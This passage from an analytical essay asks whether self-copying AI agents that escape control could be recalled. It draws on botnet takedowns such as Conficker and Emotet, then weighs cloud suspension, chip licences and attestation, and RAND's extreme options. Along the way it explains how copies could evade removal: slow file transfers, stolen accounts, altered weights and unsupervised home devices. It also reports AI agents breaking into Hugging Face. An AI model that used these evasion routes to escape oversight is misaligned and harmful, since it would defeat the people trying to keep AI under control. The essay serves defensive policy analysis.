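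That month Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and the organisations that run the internet's address system formed the Conficker Working Group. Infected computers checked a daily list of web addresses for instructions, at first 250 a day, and the group set out to register or block all of them. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) recount in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* that two small mistakes in March let the worm's authors reach some of the machines and upgrade them. The group then had to deal with 50,000 addresses a day. It still mostly kept the worm's authors out, and they eventually abandoned the botnet.

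But Conficker did not need orders to spread. A year after the group cut off most of the machines, the botnet still had well over 6 million, according to Dark Reading's *Conficker Dead -- Long Live Conficker*. Infections peaked only around the end of 2010, probably because the worm had run out of vulnerable machines. They then fell by a median of 37 per cent a year across the 62 countries that Asghari and colleagues studied. Nearly a million machines still carried the worm six years after the campaign began. At the median rate, a million infections would take about 15 more years to fall to a thousand.

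The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, lists the failure to clean infected machines as the biggest failure of the campaign against the Conficker worm. National centres in Germany, Australia, Japan and several other countries passed lists of infections to internet providers and helped owners clean their machines. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that infections fell faster in those countries. Some providers may have ignored the lists because criminals no longer controlled the worm and it seemed harmless. But infected machines were also open to other attacks. About 15 per cent of the internet addresses in GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, also appeared in the Conficker records. The overlap was 6 per cent when the researchers matched the two day by day.

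The Conficker figures suggest that the worked example of an AI population may overstate how fast copies disappear from neglected machines. In the example, copies disappear at a rate of 0.05 a day when nobody hunts them, but Conficker infections fell by only about 0.0013 a day. The Conficker figure is net of new infections, so owners were cleaning machines somewhat faster than this. Still, a copy on a machine that nobody looks after might last for years rather than 20 days.

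### WannaCry

WannaCry spread in May 2017, encrypting the files on each computer and demanding a ransom. Before encrypting anything, each copy tried to contact a particular web address and stopped if it got an answer. A security researcher registered the address, which nobody owned, and this halted the attack about seven hours after it started. The researcher needed no warrant and no help from the owners of the infected machines.

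*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) describes the address as an accidental kill switch. It estimates that WannaCry caused about $1 billion of damage, and that modest changes to its code could have raised this to around $100 billion in the worst case. WannaCry was therefore contained quickly more because of an oddity in its code than because of strong defences. Registering the address also did not repair any computers. The following month, a worm called NotPetya used the same hacking tools, leaked from the US National Security Agency, and did roughly $10 billion of damage.

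### Deleting malware through its own servers

Emotet began in 2014 as a program for attacking bank accounts and grew into a service that sold other criminals access to infected computers. In January 2021 authorities from eight countries, including the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Ukraine, took control of its several hundred servers, as Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) describes. The US Justice Department estimated that about 1.6 million computers were infected over the preceding nine months.

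Police then placed their own file on the captured servers, and infected computers downloaded it as a routine Emotet update. The file cut them off from the criminals. On 25 April a command from German police uninstalled the malware from roughly a million computers, according to SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation*, and the owners did not have to do anything.

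The Record reported in *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* that Emotet was back by November, almost ten months after police took its servers. Emotet's operators rebuilt it with the help of TrickBot, a botnet that Emotet had helped to spread. TrickBot had survived a takedown in 2020, and Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues counted more than 140,000 TrickBot victims after that takedown.

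The FBI used a similar method against PlugX, a spying program that hackers working for the Chinese government had installed on computers in many countries. In September 2023, a French security company found the server that controlled it, and by July 2024 French police had taken over the infrastructure. PlugX had a command for deleting itself, so the FBI tested the command and asked a court for permission to send it to computers in the United States. The Justice Department said the FBI removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks under nine warrants, the first in August 2024 and the last expiring on 3 January 2025.

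Owners got no warning beforehand, in case the hackers found out and changed the malware, according to TechTarget's *FBI removes Chinese PlugX malware from 4,258 U.S. computers*. Internet providers told the owners afterwards. The operation thoroughly cleaned the machines it covered, but researchers had found PlugX in more than 170 countries, and American warrants applied only to machines in the United States.

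### Android TV boxes

The largest recent botnets consist mostly of cheap TV boxes, the kind of device Zhou and Freeman expect small AI models to spread across. Criminals use these botnets to flood websites with traffic, fake views of adverts, and rent out the box owners' internet connections to people who want to hide their own.

Kimwolf split off from an older botnet, Aisuru, in October 2025. By December it had about 1.8 million devices, and unknown parties had taken down its command addresses at least three times that month, according to TechRadar's *A massive new DDoS botnet has already snared 1.8 million devices*. Its operators restored the botnet each time. In January 2026 the security firm Synthient published the weakness Kimwolf was using to spread. Dozens of companies whose networks Kimwolf had exploited then fixed the problem, which broke the botnet into smaller pieces.

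In March, the US Justice Department and authorities in Canada and Germany acted against four botnets, including Kimwolf and Aisuru. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that an investigative arm of the US Defense Department seized domains and servers under warrants, with help from nearly two dozen technology companies. Police arrested an alleged Kimwolf operator in May. But CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* reports that a new version had been active since February, with a command system designed so that no company could be ordered to switch it off. It is unclear whether its designers were the original operators. Other botnets had meanwhile copied Kimwolf's method and were competing for the same devices, so a vulnerable device cleared of one botnet may be infected by another.

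BADBOX, a second family, has reappeared twice. Researchers found it on more than 74,000 devices in 2023 and its successor on more than 10 million in 2025. Zorz (2026) reports in *Infected TV boxes in BADBOX 3.0 rent out their owners' home internet* that the security company HUMAN disrupted a third version, which reused parts of both earlier ones. At its peak, that version generated about 40 billion ad requests a day.

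On 2 November 2026 Google and its partners acted against XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million TV boxes. The manufacturer had arranged for the boxes to load the malware when customers first switched them on. Google took legal action to shut down the domains and servers that controlled the boxes, and expected to cut criminals off from at least 10 million other devices, according to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026). Cutting off a box does not remove the malware from it, and a month is too short to tell whether the botnet will return.

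The counts for these botnets are rough, and adding them together would count some devices more than once, because one device can belong to several botnets. It is also hard to tell whether a takedown has worked. In July 2026 Google and the FBI acted against NetNut, a company that sold access to at least 2 million devices. Google (2026) warned that such a company can seem to recover when it is buying capacity from competitors.

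### Contained, dormant or rebuilt

| Case | Reported size | Main action | What was left | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry | About $1 billion of damage | A researcher registered one address after about seven hours | Computers with the same flaw | Contained |
| PlugX in the United States | 4,258 computers and networks | FBI deleted it under court warrants over about five months | Infections in other countries | Contained in one country |
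| Conficker | Well over 6 million computers | Industry group took over its command addresses from 2009 | Nearly a million computers after six years | Dormant but present |
| XCPE | 1.3 million TV boxes | Google took legal action against domains and servers in November 2026 | The boxes, still in people's homes | Dormant so far |
| Emotet | 1.6 million computers | Police in eight countries seized its servers, then uninstalled it three months later | Its operators and a friendly botnet | Rebuilt by November 2021 |
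| Kimwolf | 1.8 million devices in December 2025 | Three governments seized domains and servers in March 2026 | Vulnerable boxes and a new version | Rebuilt |
| BADBOX | 74,000 devices, then over 10 million | Security companies exposed and disrupted it | Reusable parts and new infected boxes | Rebuilt twice |

The speed of removal depended mostly on whether the malware had a central command point and whether anyone could reach the owners of infected computers. By capturing the command point, police could stop new orders at once. With Emotet and PlugX, they could also delete the malware without the owners' help. According to the Justice Department, the FBI did the same in 2023 to Qakbot, which had infected more than 700,000 computers, by redirecting its traffic to servers that sent out an uninstaller.

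The Conficker Working Group used the addresses it captured only to block the worm's authors and record which machines contacted them. Cleaning the machines was up to their owners, most of whom probably didn't know anything was wrong. Owners of TV boxes are even harder to help. When the manufacturer installed the malware, resetting the box may bring it back, and HUMAN advises people to consider getting rid of a device that behaves strangely.

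Some botnets came back for reasons other than these two features. Emotet returned after police had removed it from about a million machines, because its operators were still free and still wanted the income. Demand for botnets is also strong. In one week of June 2026, Google saw 316 separate groups of attackers using what appeared to be NetNut's devices. The rebuilt botnets are therefore good evidence of what criminals would do with a profitable AI botnet, but weaker evidence about an agent with no human backers, which would have to do the rebuilding itself.

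Conficker is the better precedent for that agent. The number of infected machines kept growing for more than a year after defenders had cut most of them off from the worm's creators, even though a patch existed for the flaw it first used. A fixed program that could not reason sustained itself without human help and spread faster than owners removed it.

### When the malware carries a model

An agent that carries its own weights and makes its own decisions needs no command server. Defenders would have no address to seize and probably no update system for sending an uninstaller. Removing it would then be more like the machine-by-machine clean-up of Conficker than the police operation that uninstalled Emotet in a single afternoon. The Toronto worm would be a partial exception because it uses shared GPU machines.

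An agent could also respond to defenders without waiting for a programmer. Conficker's developers had to write each upgrade, and they could no longer deliver upgrades once the working group shut them out. Kimwolf's operators had to repair their command system after every takedown. If the software could do this work itself, arresting the people behind it would no longer stop it from changing. This might make little difference on neglected machines, since Conficker lasted on them for years without upgrades.

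However, carrying a model makes a worm much larger and easier to notice in transit. Most worms take up a few megabytes or less, while the 119-gigabyte Qwen file is more than ten thousand times as large. Agents also take time to think, which slows the worm's spread. The Toronto worm took about five days to copy itself to half of its 33-machine network and needed hundreds of queries to its model for each target, according to The Executive Brief's *Free AI models can now write worms that spread through enterprise networks*. Starting from one machine, that is a doubling about every 30 hours. By comparison, WannaCry did its damage in seven hours, and Kimwolf infected millions of boxes almost overnight.

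At that pace, defenders would have more time than they had against WannaCry, but they might not use it. The Conficker Working Group had daily records of the internet addresses of infected machines for nearly six years, yet a million machines stayed infected. The boxes in BADBOX 3.0 played video adverts in a hidden window, and their owners kept using them. Being easy to notice helps on a company network, where somebody is paid to investigate, but much less in a home, unless internet providers look for the traffic and act on it.

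### Would leftover agents be tolerable?

These cases give considerable support to doubts that escaped AI could be recalled. Conficker survived even though a patch was available, an international working group fought it and its authors had given up. Emotet's removal was about as complete as that of any large botnet, but Emotet returned less than seven months later. None of these removal campaigns is known to have eliminated a widespread infection worldwide.

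The same cases also show that the internet can function with a lot of malware on it. Most of the harm from Conficker ended long before the infections did. After Kimwolf broke into smaller pieces, network operators found its attacks far easier to manage. Halstead and Righetti note that individual hackers regularly launched worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems between 1998 and 2005. They add that better security has since made this much harder.

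The eradication rate was low partly because nobody was willing to pay much for removal. An internet provider that helps a customer remove a dormant worm spends money and gains almost nothing. Governments never treated the last million Conficker machines as an emergency, so we can't use the record to estimate how many would have remained after an emergency response. It is better evidence of what happens when defenders lose interest.

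Malware is a less reliable guide to whether leftover AI copies would be tolerable than to whether they would survive. The machines still infected with Conficker were fairly harmless because defenders controlled the addresses from which they took orders. An AI agent would keep its instructions and all its abilities even after losing contact with everyone, so breaking up the population would not make the remaining copies harmless.

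Suppression would still reduce any harm that depends on the number of copies. Kimwolf could knock websites offline because so many devices attacked at once, and fraud by AI copies would presumably shrink as their number fell. Takedowns that removed 87 per cent of the copies, as in the worked example, would prevent most harm of this kind. Suppression might well be good enough for small models on household devices with little combined computing power.

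Removing most copies would not be enough against an agent that could do great damage with only a few. Halstead and Righetti argue that the main obstacle to another WannaCry is the difficulty of developing what they call an elite exploit, a way of taking over widely used software that spreads without any action by the user. An agent that could develop one could turn a few leftover copies into a very large outbreak. In a survey they ran before Anthropic released its Mythos model, the median expert expected that by 2031 AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop elite exploits within three months. The median superforecaster (a person with a strong record of predictions) expected this by 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative. The survey had only 17 to 21 respondents in each round, and it asked about people using AI rather than agents acting alone.

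Copies of an AI agent that seem tolerable one year could download a better model the next. Surviving copies of Conficker could not improve as long as defenders controlled their command addresses, so a provider that ignored them was taking a fairly predictable risk. A provider that left an AI agent running would have to keep checking whether it was still harmless.

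## Tools that could recall escaped copies

An agent that carries its own weights has no command server for police to seize, but it still needs a computer and a network connection, and often an account and money. Companies and governments control many of these, which gives them ways to stop some of the copies.

A tool that removes every copy it reaches can still fail to achieve recall if it covers too few hosts. In the worked example, where copies double every 3 days, defenders have to cut the average lifetime of a copy from 20 days to less than 3.6 to shrink the population. If a tool removes copies within a day on the hosts it covers, and copies elsewhere last the usual 20 days, it has to cover about 87 per cent of the hosts where new copies land. If it covers half of them, the average lifetime is 10.5 days and the population keeps growing. Nobody has counted the possible hosts for any kind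 of copy, so each tool's actual coverage is a matter of judgement. An agent might also learn to avoid the hosts where its copies keep disappearing.

### Cutting off the model

A company that runs a model on its own servers can already stop every agent that depends on those servers, wherever the agent's harness runs. This would not stop agents that use open-weight models or stolen weights on other machines.

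Withdrawing a model from everyone is drastic, so a company would normally start by closing the agent's account. The agent could then open another account, though identity checks would make this harder. PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks, Anthropic Says* (2026) reports that Anthropic was preparing to ask some users for government-issued identity documents and, in some cases, selfies. Such checks would not stop an agent using a key stolen from a customer who has already passed them.

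Two American proposals would let the government trigger this kind of cut-off. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order the shutdown of a system that can cause "catastrophic harm", according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* (2026). Rijo's *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (2026) describes a separate draft that would let courts halt a model for 45 days. The draft sets thresholds of 10^25 computing operations and $500 million in revenue.

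Both proposals would add legal force to a shutdown switch that developers mostly already have, but neither could give a developer control over a file that strangers hold. A 45-day halt might not even permanently stop a personality self-replicator (an agent made of text files that calls a company's model), since someone could restart it when the order expired.

### Suspending rented computers

A cloud provider can stop a rented machine within minutes, which ends the copy running on it even if the copy has its own weights. Account suspension is therefore the most useful existing tool against a self-sufficient agent that rents its hosts. Providers typically act when a bill goes unpaid, when another network's operator reports an attack, or when they detect unusual activity themselves. They can also stop a customer's rented machine that the agent has broken into, though this interrupts the customer's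 own work. Suspension doesn't work against copies on machines that people and companies own themselves, or at hosting companies that ignore complaints.

A suspended agent can sign up again under a new name. Identity checks make this harder. They also let a provider link accounts that used the same documents, so finding one copy could lead to many others. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring such checks. Baker Botts, a law firm, explains that American cloud providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers, keep records, and report foreigners who used their machines to train large AI models that could be used for malicious hacking.

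The rule was proposed but has not taken effect, according to its entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents (*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*). Its text, reproduced by Justia (2024), relies on two presidential orders. Donald Trump issued the one on identity checks in January 2021, at the end of his first term. The other was Joe Biden's order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The Commerce Department could therefore still revive the identity checks. These matter more for recall than the training reports, because an agent that copies a finished model does not train anything. But the checks would apply only to foreign customers, so an agent with a stolen American identity might avoid them.

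A stricter rule, in force since 19 November 2026, addresses remote access to chips. Since 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, had held that renting out computing power was not an export. Data centres abroad could therefore rent Chinese companies access to chips that nobody could legally ship to them, as Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of chip power, in one data centre or several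 linked ones.

An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800 on that measure, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. The rule will make data centres find out more about their largest customers, but even a 5-trillion-parameter copy would use only 63 accelerators, far too few to count as one of those customers.

Other proposals might help providers notice smaller customers. The Cloud Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to NewKerala's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests that auditors could check how much computing capacity providers give each customer, and rates this as moderately effective for enforcing export controls. An audit might well expose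 a fictitious company renting 63 linked accelerators, but a single rented GPU would probably look like an ordinary purchase.

### Money and downloads

Banks, card companies and cryptocurrency exchanges can already freeze an agent's funds after a fraud report or a court order, which affects every copy that pays from the same account. A copy may still run until the end of the month if the agent has paid its host for the month in advance. An agent can also hold cryptocurrency in its own wallet. The companies that issue some dollar-linked tokens can freeze them there, but nobody can freeze bitcoin in the same way. Freezing funds has no direct effect on a copy that runs on a hijacked computer, since the owner pays for the electricity.

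Sites such as Hugging Face can remove a model's weights at the request of its owner or under their own rules. Removal slows only agents that download the weights for each new copy.

The legal grounds for removal are also weaker for many open-weight models than they were for LLaMA. Meta could claim copyright, but many developers now release weights under licences that let anyone redistribute them. Export law is little help either. BIS created a category for AI model weights in January 2025, said four months later that it would not enforce it, and formally removed it in the November rule.

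### Cutting connections

The organisations that run the internet's address system can switch off a domain name, and this was one of the main methods used against botnets. It works against an agent only if the agent uses a domain, for example to find its other copies or collect messages, and a self-sufficient agent can do without one.

Of the existing tools, the ones internet providers have cover the largest share of household hosts, because almost every home device connects through a provider. Providers can disconnect a customer, block certain traffic or tell the customer which device seems to be infected.

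Relying on internet providers has two problems. First, a disconnected copy keeps running, so somebody still has to clean or unplug the device before it goes back online. Second, providers have to recognise the copying. Zhou and Freeman expected large transfers between TV boxes to be visible, but an agent could send the file slowly. At 1 megabit a second, about as much as a video call uses, a 4-gigabyte model takes nine hours to transfer, which is a short delay for a population that doubles every 3 days.

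The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would also have affected some network companies. Slack, Duffy and colleagues point out in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that the proposal's definition of a cloud service included proxy services, domain name resolution and content delivery networks, which store copies of files close to users. Identity checks at these companies could help investigators trace an agent that hides behind a proxy, though not one that routes its traffic through hacked home devices.

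### Cleaning machines under a warrant

Courts can authorise police to delete software from other people's computers, as they did with the PlugX malware. Police need a list of infected machines, and a warrant normally covers machines in only one country. They also need a way to access the software, and an escaped agent may have no uninstall command or update system for them to use.

Police would then have to break into each machine, perhaps through the same flaw that the agent used, though the agent might have fixed that flaw to keep out rivals. A manufacturer could more easily send its devices an update that deletes the copy and fixes the flaw. This would work well for phones and laptops whose makers still support them, but many cheap TV boxes get no updates, and some came with malware installed by their makers.

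If a copy is in a data centre, a court can order the operator to switch off the machines, so police don't need to break in.

### Controls inside the chip

Researchers have proposed several ways to build controls into AI accelerators, most of them designed to catch smuggled chips or verify treaties. How well these controls would work against escaped agents is therefore largely a matter of inference.

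**Location verification** is the closest to widespread use. A landmark server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns, and the server times the reply. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 2 milliseconds is at most 300 km away. Delaying the reply can make the chip seem farther away, but making it seem nearer requires copying the key or moving the chip. Replies to several servers narrow down the area. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American think tank, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best.

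On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software checks GPUs' locations using signal delays and data about the servers, and it already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). That is a small part of the millions Nvidia has sold. Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start.

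Congress may soon require some kind of chip tracking. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department set rules for tracking exported AI chips, either by location or by monitoring inventories. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The Act was not yet law the next day, when Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the final package was due within days.

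People in the industry have disagreed about whether the tracking is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called it "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it. Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence two weeks later, which makes Foster's account easier to believe.

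However, the Act might not lead to remote tracking, because the version that a House committee passed in March lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including periodic inspections. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that owners could prepare for periodic inspections. A 2026 indictment described by Avellar and Grunewald gives this worry some basis. Prosecutors allege that smugglers showed inspectors dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers after shipping the real ones to China.

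Even perfect location tracking would show only where a chip is, not what it is running. An agent that breaks into a GPU in Frankfurt doesn't move it, so a location check would find nothing wrong. Location checks would help with recall mainly by giving defenders an up-to-date list of accelerators and the companies that operate them, so they would know whom to call.

**Remote attestation** comes closer to what recall needs. It lets a computer use a key built into its hardware to prove to someone elsewhere that it is running particular software, unmodified. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) explains that the proof can cover a whole virtual machine, including an agent's harness and its model weights. Defenders could use attestation to block a list of forbidden models, but an agent could get past the list by changing one number in its weights. Or they could allow only approved software, which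 would block unknown copies but would require everyone who uses the chips to get approval first. An approved model could still misbehave, and an agent might take over an approved system after it had started. *Who Governs the Machine?* argues that overseers need proof of what an agent is able to do, as well as knowing that it runs on verified hardware.

**Expiring licences** are the only chip-level measure that would by itself stop a copy. The chip works only while it holds a valid licence, signed digitally by an authority. *Resourced Authority* (2026) describes a design in which the licence sets an expiry date and a budget in units the chip can count, such as operations, words processed or running time. The chip checks both without contacting anyone, so an agent can't escape the limits by going offline. A hidden agent would also use up the owner's budget, which the owner might notice.

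But the agent would be using a chip whose legitimate owner keeps renewing the licence, so the authority would have to know which chips host copies or else stop renewing everybody's licences. Even if it knew as soon as a copy arrived and refused to renew that chip's licence, the chip would on average have half its licence period left. With 30-day licences, each copy in the worked example would make about 2.7 others before its chip stopped. For the population to shrink, licences would have to expire about every eight days, or more often if the authority took time to find the copies.

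No current chips have such licences. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers software-based location checks feasible in the near term, but cites an assessment that on-chip metering has no working prototypes. The H100's existing counters for the operations it performs provide part of the groundwork. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), existing chips cannot gain location verification or licensing unless they already have certain firmware, the low-level software built into a device. Chips without that firmware will lack these controls for as long as they remain in use.

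Nvidia's software allows some installed data-centre GPUs to take part in location checks if their operators cooperate. The Chip Security Act would not extend this to all hardware already sold. The March text applies to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so it would not cover a chip that stays with its present owner or never leaves the United States. Tracking advanced AI chips would also not cover the cheap processors in household devices.

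### How far the tools reach each kind of copy

The table compares three kinds of copy: a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) that needs a data centre, a mid-sized open-weight model on one accelerator, and a small open-weight model on household devices. No public evidence shows that the small models can spread without help yet.

| Tool | Frontier model in a data centre | Mid-sized model on one accelerator | Small model on household devices |
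|---|---|---|---|
| Developer cuts off access | Complete while the developer holds the weights; none after a theft | None | None |
| Cloud provider suspends account | Strong, since few sites are suitable | Strong for rented GPUs; misses private machines | Almost none |
| Payment company freezes funds | Strong if the copy rents its hosts | Moderate if it rents; none on stolen hosts | None |
| Sharing site removes the weights | None if the weights were never public | Slows copies that download them | Slows copies that download them |
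| Internet provider or registry cuts connections | Can isolate the site | Can isolate the machine | Widest reach of any existing tool, but the copy keeps running |
| Court orders cleaning | An order to the operator is enough | Works where police can find a way in | Needs a way into each device |
| Location verification | Helps defenders find suitable sites | Locates some chips, but not copies | None |
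| Remote attestation | Possible on recent chips, if operators require it | Possible on some data-centre chips | None in practice |
| Expiring licences | Future chips only | Future chips only, probably not gaming GPUs | None |

Recall is most plausible for the frontier model. It needs 63 linked accelerators, which somebody has to house, power and cool, so almost every suitable host has an operator whom the authorities can contact. An escaped copy could also be noticed, because renting the accelerators produces a large bill and stealing them deprives paying customers of their machines. Several tools could work against the same copy, and the authorities may need only one to succeed. Coverage of 87 per cent seems achievable if operators in the main countries cooperate. The exception is a copy that a data centre's operator, or its government, wants to keep running.

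The tools are much less complete for the mid-sized model. Cloud providers can quickly clear it from rented GPUs, but a model of up to about 40 billion parameters can also run on a top gaming GPU in a home or office. No cloud provider can suspend such a machine, and its chip will probably never need a licence. Recall would depend on how many copies were on private machines, and on whether internet providers and owners acted within days. In the worked example, if more than about 13 per cent of new copies reached hosts where nobody acted, removing all the others within a day would not be enough.

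The tools are weakest against a small model on household devices. It needs no rented servers or account, and it runs on chips that no proposed control covers. Only internet providers can reach most of its hosts, and they can't switch a device off. The main limit on such a copy is still that small models are not very capable.

### Noticing the escape

All these tools depend on somebody first noticing that a copy exists. When OpenAI's agents acted outside their tests in 2026, the company could have switched them off at any time, but it learned that they had broken into Hugging Face only about a week afterwards, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). In the worked example, a week's delay means five times as many copies to remove.

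Detection is harder once the copies run on other people's machines. Thousands of customers run Qwen on rented GPUs for ordinary reasons, and a rogue copy of Qwen looks much the same from the outside. Cloud providers generally don't inspect what their customers run, so they would have to rely on outward signs, such as attacks on other machines, large outgoing transfers or a customer who fails an identity check. An agent that rents a GPU and does legal freelance work might show none of these signs.

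Defenders would benefit from knowing in advance what to look for. A bill introduced in the House of Representatives in June 2026 would require developers of frontier models to report the models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The authorities could learn from such reports which models can copy themselves, but not whether a model had started to do so.

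Finding one copy should make it easier to find others. Investigators could study its harness, trace where it came from and where it sent files, and look for other uses of the same payment accounts. Providers could then search their own networks for the same signs. How much this would help depends on how similar the copies are, and those in the Palisade experiments varied.

### What has to be in place beforehand

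Defenders can use some tools after an escape without preparing them in advance. Providers can suspend accounts, banks can freeze funds, file-sharing sites can remove files, and courts can issue warrants, all under their existing powers. Preparation would still speed up these responses, for example if cloud companies in different countries already had a way to send each other urgent warnings.

Other tools work only if somebody has installed them in advance. Manufacturers must build chip licences and attestation keys into the hardware. If every accelerator sold from 2028 onwards had a licence system and owners kept their chips for five years, unlicensed chips would remain in use until about 2033. An agent could run on the older chips, so licences would at first limit only models that need the newest hardware.

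Identity checks also have to be in place before an escape, because a provider that let an agent sign up with only an email address has no documents to match against its other accounts. Cloud companies have to keep logs in advance too, since they can't trace copies that spread last month without a record of which machines exchanged large files then. A developer that wants to be able to shut down every copy has to stop anyone from taking the weights, because after a theft it controls only the copies on its own servers.

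The most useful preparation for household devices would be a way for manufacturers to send security updates to everything they sell, for as long as people use it. A buyer can't add an update system later to a $55 TV box whose maker has disappeared.

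## Why available tools might not be used

An escape can become irreversible even while removing the copies is still physically possible. The fourth premise of the irreversibility argument allows for this, since removal may require sacrifices that those in charge would not accept. Governments might also lack authority over the machines involved, or put off the decision until the job has grown too large.

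### Pulses, shutdowns and hunter-killers

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a think tank, complained in Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) that people "throw out these wild options" without asking whether they would work. His *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) examined three that could reach the whole world and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice. He assumed an AI that had spread worldwide, or soon would, and that posed an imminent and catastrophic threat to people and the US government.

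The most destructive option is to explode nuclear warheads high above the Earth. Each explosion sends out an electromagnetic pulse, which wires on the ground pick up like antennas, carrying a surge of voltage into connected equipment. At full strength, the pulse would induce about 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long, which could destroy small electronic components. But a building with metal walls and no windows weakens the field tenfold, and Vermeer suspects that large computing sites are well shielded. The pulse might do more damage to the power grid, which people need as much as the AI does.

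The electromagnetic pulse from each explosion would exceed three-quarters of its full strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Other nuclear powers would see what looked like a first strike and might retaliate. Nobody can find out how much equipment would fail without trying it, and Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option. It would also be a poor way to recall copies, because the damage depends partly on whether a device is switched on and how much cable is attached to it. A weights file on a disk in a drawer would have a good chance of surviving.

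Governments might try to stop the copies from spreading and coordinating by shutting down the internet. Vermeer considers three methods, which they could combine. The internet consists of roughly 200,000 networks that announce to one another which addresses they can reach. If the largest ones, known as backbone or Tier 1 providers, all withdrew those announcements at once, nearly everything would become unreachable. However, the US government would need control of most of these companies, and most of them are probably abroad. Automatic monitoring might also reverse the change.

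Attacking the domain name system, which translates names into numerical addresses, looks easier, but a capable agent could still use the addresses directly. Twelve organisations run the system's 13 root servers. Nine are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. If all the root servers went down, most lookups would fail after about a day, once the records stored elsewhere expired.

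The remaining method is physical disconnection. Networks meet at more than 1,000 exchange points, and over 600 undersea cables are in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would still carry some. Vermeer expects that even a much larger effort would slow global traffic rather than halt it.

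Any of these shutdowns could disrupt banking, public safety and the control systems of power and water plants. Vermeer points out that they would contain the AI without removing it. Even after a perfect shutdown, the copies in the worked example would take about nine months to disappear on their own, and a government seems unlikely to keep the internet off for that long. Defenders could clean the machines sooner, but without the connections they normally use to send patches, suspend accounts and talk to one another.

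Vermeer's third option is to send specialised AI against the rogue one. In one version, self-copying programs he calls digital vermin would spread to the same machines and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. In the other, a "hunter/killer" AI would break into infected machines and delete the rogue. Either would need advanced hacking skills. Designers could build in a kill switch, but the rogue AI might find and use it. A hunter-killer would also have to stay under human control, and Vermeer doubts whether it could beat an AI without that constraint. Its main advantage would be computing power, since its makers could give it whole data centres while the rogue would have to use whatever machines it could find.

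Vermeer rates this option as more likely to work than the others, though still highly speculative. It would do less damage than a pulse or a shutdown if it worked. If it went wrong, defenders would have to remove two self-copying populations.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread worldwide, and that prevention therefore matters most. This supports the irreversibility argument, but only for the extreme case he assumed. He deliberately left out more local measures, such as dividing up networks and cutting power to data centres, and says these would probably be better where defenders can identify specific targets. He also considered only measures that one country could take alone, which excluded the kind of joint operation that police and companies have used against botnets.

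### Copies in other countries

The local measures require authority over the machine. A cloud company's customer contracts usually let it switch off its own machines in any country where it operates, but it can only block traffic from other people's machines and complain to whoever runs them.

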